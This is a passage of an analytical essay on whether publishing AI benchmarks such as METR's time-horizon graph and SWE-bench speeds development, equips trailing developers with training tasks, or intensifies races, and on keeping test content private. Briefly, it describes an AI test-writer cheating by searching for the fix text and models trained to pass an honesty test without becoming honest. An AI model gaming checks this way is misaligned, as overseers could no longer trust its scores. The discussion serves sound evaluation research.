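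Sequoia's article shows that investors used the graph to argue for investment, but not that anyone invested more because of it. AI companies' revenue was already growing several-fold a year, which would interest venture capitalists even without the graph. Sequoia also used METR's original doubling time of seven months, although the recent trend was roughly twice as fast. An investor relying on the graph would probably have checked the latest figures.

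*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* infers the effect on funding from Sequoia's fame and venture capitalists' tendency to follow one another. *How to game the METR plot* reports a similar suspicion based on anecdotes, including roon's remark, and states that its author has "not been in any boardrooms".

The gap between public and private measurements is a better reason to worry about investors than these anecdotes. Naam estimates from Epoch AI's index that by September 2026 the best models had a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times the central figure OpenAI later published for research inside the company, which works out at about 12 minutes. The two figures cover very different kinds of work, so both could be reasonable. But until OpenAI published its figure, most investors could not see the difference, although OpenAI's managers could. An investor who read the graph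 as a forecast of useful office work might have invested more than the developers' private data justified.

The essay's other main argument compares METR's graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore, who ran a chip company, called the law "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy" in 2000. Companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly than the curve, so they all invested enough to keep up. The essay argues that METR's graph is likewise causing some of the progress it predicts, even if no developer trains on METR's tasks or tries to raise its score.

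The METR researcher had already given a reason to doubt this comparison. Moore's law probably sped up progress because chip companies could plan for the next generation, and a time horizon is much harder to plan for. A chip company can design smaller components and order machines to make them, but nobody knows how to design a model that will succeed at half of all 40-hour tasks. AI developers plan their spending on computers and data, then find out what the model can do.

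Even so, a loose target can put pressure on people. If a new model falls below a well-known trend line, investors may question its manager, whose easiest response is to spend more. This kind of pressure existed long before METR's graph, because developers compare their models on dozens of other tests. The graph would speed up development in this way only if it added to that pressure, and so far nobody has shown that it does.

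A reader commenting on a forum copy of *measuring is not enough anymore* raised three objections. The first was that the graph couldn't have affected any model released before it, up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is true, but it doesn't apply to later models. The second was that AI progress follows scaling laws, which relate a model's ability to its size, data and computing power and, unlike Moore's law, don't depend on anybody's will. But people decide how much computing power to buy, and the essay's concern is that the graph influences those decisions.

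*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* favors tests that imply how AI development should change, such as tests of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. The reader's last objection, that METR also uses time horizons for safety judgments, is stronger. For example, METR extended the time-horizon trend to argue that development beyond GPT-5.1 would pose low risk over the next six months. Forecasters used the same trend to estimate when AI might automate programming. If METR stopped measuring general ability, it would have to base its safety judgments on something else or trust the developers' figures.

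The essay concedes that governments seem to learn from the graph, and that their interests are probably closer to the public's than companies' interests are. Its writer believes that the graph increases the risk overall, but is unsure. The essay therefore disagrees with METR mostly about who learns more from the graph. METR thinks the public does, because companies already share its conclusion. The essay says industry learns more, because ordinary people who use AI every day already have a decent idea of what it can do.

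Both could have been right at different times. In March 2025, few voters had used an agent that could work for an hour, and a graph might have surprised them. By October 2026, Anthropic was telling investors in a public filing that it planned to have AI improve AI. Once companies say this openly, investors and the public both learn less from the graph.

### Has anyone measured the effect?

No quantitative study appears to have tested whether public measurement speeds up AI development. People in this dispute offer guesses, anecdotes and lists of signs to look for. The trend is a rough check, because a large effect should show up as a change of pace after March 2025.

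In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), David Rein of METR recalled that METR made the first version of the graph around December 2024, using only that year's models, and that their horizons were already doubling about every four months. The estimated doubling time rose to seven months when METR added models going back to 2019. Rein thought the four-month trend had continued since the first version, but with very low confidence, because there were only 10 to 15 data points.

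At that rate, the time horizon would grow about 4.8-fold in nine months. According to METR's January note, it grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper. Those figures imply that progress was about 15% faster than the earlier trend, but METR's estimates for the best models were far too uncertain to show that progress had sped up.

It is also hard to blame the graph for faster AI progress. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, before METR published the graph, and METR attributed Anthropic's later speed-up to causes inside the company. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons, the effective computing power behind models and AI companies' revenue were all growing about tenfold a year. Any effect the graph had would be nearly impossible to separate from the effects of these trends.

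So the trend makes a dramatic effect unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one. If the graph made all AI development 2% faster, it would bring powerful AI about a week closer for every year that passed. After one year, time horizons would be only about 4% longer than otherwise, a difference METR could not detect.

A similar calculation gives a rough estimate of the effect of extra investment. Suppose spending on AI computing triples every year, and the graph permanently raises it by 1%. Developers would then reach each level of spending about three days sooner, or about a month sooner if the increase were 10%. These figures are probably too high because some of the extra money would only raise chip prices, though faster AI research could make a small head start grow.

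Investors' reactions might be easier to study than the pace of AI development. METR lists the date of every update to its time-horizon page, so an economist could compare how the share prices of chipmakers and AI companies moved just after surprising estimates with how they moved on ordinary days. If prices didn't react even to the biggest surprises, roon's remark about the stock market would look like just a joke. If they did, the economist could then check whether companies had raised more money as a result and spent it on larger models.

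## When does publishing a test mainly help competitors?

OpenAI and Anthropic don't need outsiders to evaluate their models, but less advanced developers might. Such a developer may have no test as good as a public one, and it could use the public test to both train and evaluate its next model.

### What trailing developers lack

Leading developers have their own tests, graders and unreleased models, so a public test mostly shows them how they compare with rivals. Trailing developers also train large models, but they may have fewer tasks to train on or less reliable ways to grade the results. Outsiders can't easily tell how large this gap is. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by staff of the Chinese developer Alibaba, reports that other companies had built tens of thousands of coding tasks without disclosing the technical details. So some trailing developers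 do have equivalent tasks, but each has had to work out how to make them.

Makers of open-weight models include large companies such as Alibaba and university groups that retrain a model someone else has released. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes what the university groups lacked. SWE-bench, the benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 software problems, came with about 19,000 extra problems for training. These included the finished solutions, but not the installed software a model needs to try out its work, or any signal of whether an attempt had succeeded. Pan and colleagues also had a limited computing budget, which was the main reason they collected only 491 successful runs for training.

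Helping a trailing developer lets it match the most capable model sooner, which shortens the lag that governments could use to prepare. It doesn't make the most capable model itself arrive sooner, as helping the leaders would. Not everyone would call the shorter lag a harm. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) released the training tasks from *SWE-smith* to make research easier to enter, which people who worry about a few companies controlling AI would count as a benefit.

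### What a rival can reuse

A headline result shows outsiders roughly how capable a model is. A rival learns that the score is achievable, but can't use it as training data.

Publishing how a test was made lets outsiders judge what its scores mean, but it also lets competitors make more tasks of the same kind. This helps competitors more when the source material is easy to get. SWE-bench builds its problems from public code, so anyone can repeat the method. FrontierMath's problems come from specialist mathematicians, whom a competitor would still have to find and pay.

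Publishing a few sample tasks lets outside experts judge whether the test resembles real work, but it also gives competitors a pattern to imitate, and AI can do much of the imitating. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model on 400 runs with problem descriptions written by people and another on 400 runs with descriptions written by AI. The first copy scored 28.0% on SWE-bench Verified and the second scored 27.8%. However, the AI was describing actual software changes, so it had much more to work from than a few sample tasks.

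If evaluators publish every task with its answer, outsiders can find mistakes. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found them in two coding benchmarks. Most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail had tests that reject valid solutions, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, were broken. A rival can train on the published tasks, but a model that merely memorises the answers becomes no more capable. This spoils the test and gives the rival little except a higher score to advertise.

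The grading software is probably more useful to a rival than the answers, because it can score new solutions. Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task several times and training favours the attempts that scored above the average. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that task. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) calculates how often this happens when a grader gives only a pass or a fail. If a model makes eight attempts with a 10% chance of success on each, all eight fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸). With a 5% chance, all eight fail 66% of the time.

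Mehta and colleagues' grader gives partial credit instead. A solution that meets 3 of 12 requirements scores 0.25, unless it breaks something that used to work, in which case it scores zero. The model can therefore learn from tasks it never fully solves. Partial credit also makes a test more informative. In its 2023 call for benchmark proposals, Open Philanthropy suggested it as a way to show progress before models could finish a whole task. An evaluator that makes its test a better early warning may thus also make it more useful for training models.

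Publishing the agent software that ran a test lets outsiders see how much of the score comes from the agent, but it also gives competitors software they can use immediately. Yang and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on SWE-bench Verified with one public agent and 53.0% with another, a gain of 19 points without further training of the model. Good agents are now easy to find, and a popular one has only about 100 lines of code. Withholding an agent therefore protects much less than it did in 2023, when METR's predecessor team kept the details of its agents private.

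Notes on why models fail help outsiders judge whether a weakness is likely to last. A rival can also learn from them what to work on, though not necessarily how to fix it. Yang and colleagues found that their model got stuck repeating itself at least ten times in more than a quarter of its runs, compared with under 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Runs with that much repetition failed 89% of the time. But simple changes to the agent that reduced the repetition did not seem to raise the score.

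Mehta and colleagues' notes are closer to a training plan. On a benchmark of new software features, their untrained model's typical failed run still passed 86% of the checks on the requested feature. In such a run, the model might leave out a requirement or test only the cases its code could handle. Mehta and colleagues link each kind of failure to a property of training tasks that discourages it. They did this analysis after training, so it didn't contribute to their model's gains, but another developer could use it to choose training tasks.

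### From SWE-bench to 800,000 training tasks

Each SWE-bench task combines a problem reported on GitHub, the code as it was at the time, and the tests that came with the eventual fix. According to *SERA* (2026), a solution must make the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. Nobody has to read the code to apply this rule, so scoring takes little effort and the rule also works well as a reward in training.

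Pan and colleagues applied this recipe to 11 software projects that SWE-bench had not used. They ran SWE-bench's scripts to extract problems and check that the known fixes passed the tests. About 200 hours of manual work produced 2,438 tasks, which they called SWE-Gym. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the tasks, kept successful runs, and trained an open-weight Alibaba model to imitate them.

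Two larger sets followed in April 2025. For R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues collected software changes that had no problem report, and sometimes no tests, and had AI write whatever was missing. For SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues, who include several of SWE-bench's creators and a researcher at Alibaba, instead took working software and broke it, partly with AI, so the original code was a known solution. Building SWE-smith cost $1,360, less than three cents per task, and took about 20 hours of one person's work.

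| Training set | Tasks | Model trained | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, December 2024 | 2,438 | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 7.0% → 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym, April 2025 | 8,135 | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 7.0% → 34.4% |
| SWE-smith, April 2025 | 50,137 | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 6.8% → 40.2% |
| SWE-Universe, February 2026 | 807,693 | Qwen3-Next-80A3 | 50.3% → over 61% |

Scores rose because of stronger teachers as well as more tasks. The SWE-smith model learned from 5,016 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model than SWE-Gym's teacher, and closed about two-thirds of the gap between its starting score and Claude's 58.2%. The tasks mattered because their tests showed which runs were worth copying, but they were of limited use at first without a better model to copy. When Pan and colleagues trained their model on its own successful runs with the same agent, it didn't improve.

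By 2026 developers depended less on such teachers. Zhang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on software tasks with hidden tests is a standard way to train coding agents. Chen and colleagues' set has about 350 times as many tasks as SWE-bench's test set. Alibaba used their method in training its flagship model, which scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified. *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes a set of about 45,000 tasks, and *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes one of about 100,000.

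Training on a smaller set of tasks can also raise a model's scores if the tasks are good. In October 2026 Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, on 1,700 tasks that experts had written in the formats of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. After one pass through the tasks, the model's score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It also improved on four benchmarks that came out after the tasks were collected, so it had learned more than how to do well on one test. On one that requires building complete software systems, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which supplied the tasks, and they ran the trained model only once on each benchmark, so the gains are somewhat uncertain.

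The quality of the tests now also limits how much models learn from training on them. Zhang and colleagues checked 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks and found that 55% had a test that would reject some correct fixes, often by requiring behaviour the problem description didn't mention. They repaired or removed these tasks, then trained one group of models on 512 checked tasks and another on 512 original ones. The first group scored 2.4 points higher on problems from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. The researchers released the corrected set, so a developer's rivals can now train on it too.

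SWE-Gym contained none of SWE-bench's test problems. If SWE-bench had published its method and scripts but kept every problem secret, Pan and colleagues could still have built much the same training set. The scoring rule is also simple enough that trailing developers would probably have thought of it eventually. SWE-bench most likely gave them a common target and saved them time, though nobody knows how much.

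People trying to measure AI's dangers funded some of this work. Open Philanthropy's request for benchmark proposals, which came from the programme that Ajeya Cotra had surveyed her colleagues about, excluded projects whose main purpose was to design better agents. Open Philanthropy then recommended $1,045,620 for a software-engineering benchmark at Princeton, led by a SWE-bench author, and $739,866 for another at Berkeley, where the R2E-Gym team was based.

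R2E-Gym mentions the Berkeley grant in its acknowledgments. SWE-smith thanks Open Philanthropy and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for funding, without saying which grant. The programme spent $25 million on many projects, so this doesn't show that it did more harm than good. But its safeguard, a rule against designing better agents, left researchers free to turn a way of making tests into a way of making training tasks.

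### Knowing how fast a rival is moving

A company that learns a rival's methods can move faster with the same effort. If it learns only the rival's pace, it gains no new technique, but it may try harder or take more risks. Anthropic redacted METR's report mainly to keep its own methods private, but the published graph still revealed Anthropic's pace.

Developers sometimes publish their own testing methods, and an evaluator that describes a method a developer has already published gives rivals little extra help. For example, Chen and colleagues began with a check that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had described in a report on one of its models, which runs each test on the code before and after the known fix. They then added their own rule, because an AI that writes tests can cheat by searching for the text of the fix without running the code.

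Whether news of a rival's pace intensifies a race depends on what companies would otherwise believe. Suppose a trailing developer thinks it is equally likely to be two months or a year behind. Skipping a three-month safety test would let it overtake the leader in the first case but not the second. It values overtaking at 10 and puts the expected harm from skipping the test, through accidents and lost trust, at 6. While it is unsure how far behind it is, its expected gain from skipping is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it runs the test. If a published measurement shows that it is only two months behind, the gain rises to 10 and it skips the test.

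If the loss from skipping is only 4, publication has the opposite effect. The unsure company skips the test, because 5 is more than 4, but would run it if it learned it was a year behind. Publishing a rival's progress is therefore most dangerous when companies underestimate how close they are to the rival, and can make a race less intense when they overestimate it.

Developers can already compare public models on dozens of tests, so another score for a released model is unlikely to change their plans much. Scores for unreleased models could be more useful to competitors. METR's graph showed how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones, which OpenAI could not have measured itself. No public evidence shows that OpenAI or any other developer changed its plans as a result.

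### When help to competitors is the point

Publishing safety work can be useful even when rivals copy it. Cotra argues that publication is the main way AI companies learn how their competitors handle safety. She often talks to company researchers who read other developers' papers, system cards and risk reports for help with practical problems, such as how to monitor a model. These documents rarely contain enough detail for a company to test a method on its own systems, and Cotra thinks such testing is necessary for developing common standards. Companies might avoid helping anyone else by sharing information privately, but she says people have tried this and found it very difficult.

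The details that help rivals most can also be the best reasons to publish a test. Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring system misses a certain kind of sabotage. If the evaluator explains the failure and how to find it, other developers can check their own systems for the same gap, whereas a score alone would only show them that someone else has a problem. Trailing developers may benefit most, because they probably have fewer people to look for such gaps.

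This argument is weaker for complete sets of tasks with their graders. A developer that trains a model to pass a public honesty test may get a model that passes it but is no more honest than before. Once models have been trained on a safety test, it can make a dangerous model look safe, which is a more serious error than a coding test overstating a model's skill. Evaluators can often share the method and the failures with other developers while keeping the test questions private.

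### Public design, private questions

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose as a general rule that a benchmark's design be published and its content hidden. The design is what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The content is the questions, the answers, the marking rule and the formula that turns the marks into a score.

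One precedent is the SAT, an American university entrance test. Its organisers keep the current questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US government similarly tests face-recognition software on data it hides from vendors, often even after a round has ended, and publishes detailed reports on the software's errors.

Truong and colleagues compare these with three AI benchmarks. Stanford's HELM is almost entirely public, so anyone can check it and any developer can train on it. Chatbot Arena gets fresh questions from its users, but its scoring formula is public, so companies can tailor their models to it. Scale AI, a data company, keeps the questions in its SEAL benchmark private. But it also supplies training data to clients, whose models may have been trained on tasks much like those in the test, and outsiders can't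 check whether they were.

The case for secrecy comes partly from economic models of how people respond to tests. If developers don't know which questions will come up, they gain less by preparing for particular ones and more by improving their AI generally. But in some of these economic models, secrecy can backfire because developers may pool their results to work out what a fixed hidden test contains, which gives an advantage to those with the best contacts.

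Private questions also make a test harder for the public to check. Zhang and colleagues could find the faults in SWE-Gym only because every task was public. Such faults are common enough to matter. Stanford HAI reports that two Stanford researchers examined thousands of benchmarks and found that as many as one in twenty were invalid. An evaluator that keeps its test private would have to let independent reviewers see the questions or ask readers to assume that it had made no such mistakes.

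Maintaining a test is also expensive. When an evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives every question. If the developer stores the questions, they may end up in training data. Evaluators therefore have to keep writing new questions and checking that they are as hard as the old ones. Otherwise, a change in scores might reflect a change in the questions instead of the models.

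*Design*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, recommends publishing stand-in tasks that show what the hidden ones are like. An evaluator that regularly replaces its questions could also publish the retired ones so outsiders could check past results for errors.

Truong and colleagues probably go too far in proposing to hide the scoring formula. Without METR's published analysis code and data, Fithian could not have shown that METR's time horizons give a misleading picture of steady progress. The proposal also protects scores better than it holds back competitors. Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym from the sort of information that a public design would contain, so keeping the test questions secret would not have stopped them.

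### One test, four releases

Suppose an evaluator has built a test of AI research ability. It has 60 tasks, such as making a small model train faster, each of which would take a skilled researcher about two days. Software grades the results. A leading developer's model scores 45% and the best trailing model 20%. A government wants to know whether AI can do much of a researcher's job, because it would then supervise developers more closely. (Such tests exist. Open Philanthropy recommended $863,143 for a benchmark of AI research ability at Princeton.)

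If the evaluator publishes only the results, officials learn that the leading model scored 45%, but not whether it had one attempt at each task or fifty. Rivals learn almost nothing they can use. If the evaluator also publishes the method, officials can interpret the score, and rivals can follow the method but still need skilled researchers to write the tasks and graders. Adding five sample tasks would let outside scientists judge whether the test resembles their own work, but would also give rivals examples to copy.

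With a full release, anyone could rerun the test and check the grader for errors. Rivals would also get 60 graded tasks and could make thousands of variations of them. Within a year or so, a high score might mean only that a developer had trained on similar tasks.

The table's values for each option are invented and cover two years. They assume that each week trailing developers save causes 0.5 units of harm, and that replacing leaked questions costs 2 units if the test stays private. They leave out any effect on investment and the cost of building the test, which is the same for every option.

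| What the evaluator publishes | Gain from better decisions | Upkeep | Weeks saved by trailing developers | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Results and method | 16 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Results, method and five sample tasks | 18 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Everything | 13 | 0 | 16 | 5 |

Publishing the method adds the most value because it makes the result much easier to interpret and saves rivals only two weeks. The samples are barely worth publishing. A full release is the worst option because it helps rivals most and the test stops being informative in its second year.

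If trailing developers already had an equivalent test, none of the options would save them any time. The net values would be 8, 14, 16 and 13, so a full release would do much better, though it would still wear out the test. If the government had already decided what to do, the gains would be zero and every option would do net harm, from −2 for the results alone to −8 for a full release.

Releasing a full test would also save rivals far less than 16 weeks if its tasks were hard to train on. Open Philanthropy's request accepted benchmarks with as few as ten or twenty tasks, even if they were expensive to run and needed people to grade them. Such a benchmark is inconvenient for an evaluator, and more so for a developer that wants to run thousands of training attempts a day.

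Publishing more of a test mainly helps competitors when no decision depends on the extra detail, developers can train on it, and trailing developers have nothing equivalent. Trailing developers already have hundreds of thousands of software tasks, so another public coding test would help them little. Good tests of research ability are harder to build and probably much scarcer, so evaluators have a stronger reason to keep those tasks and graders private.
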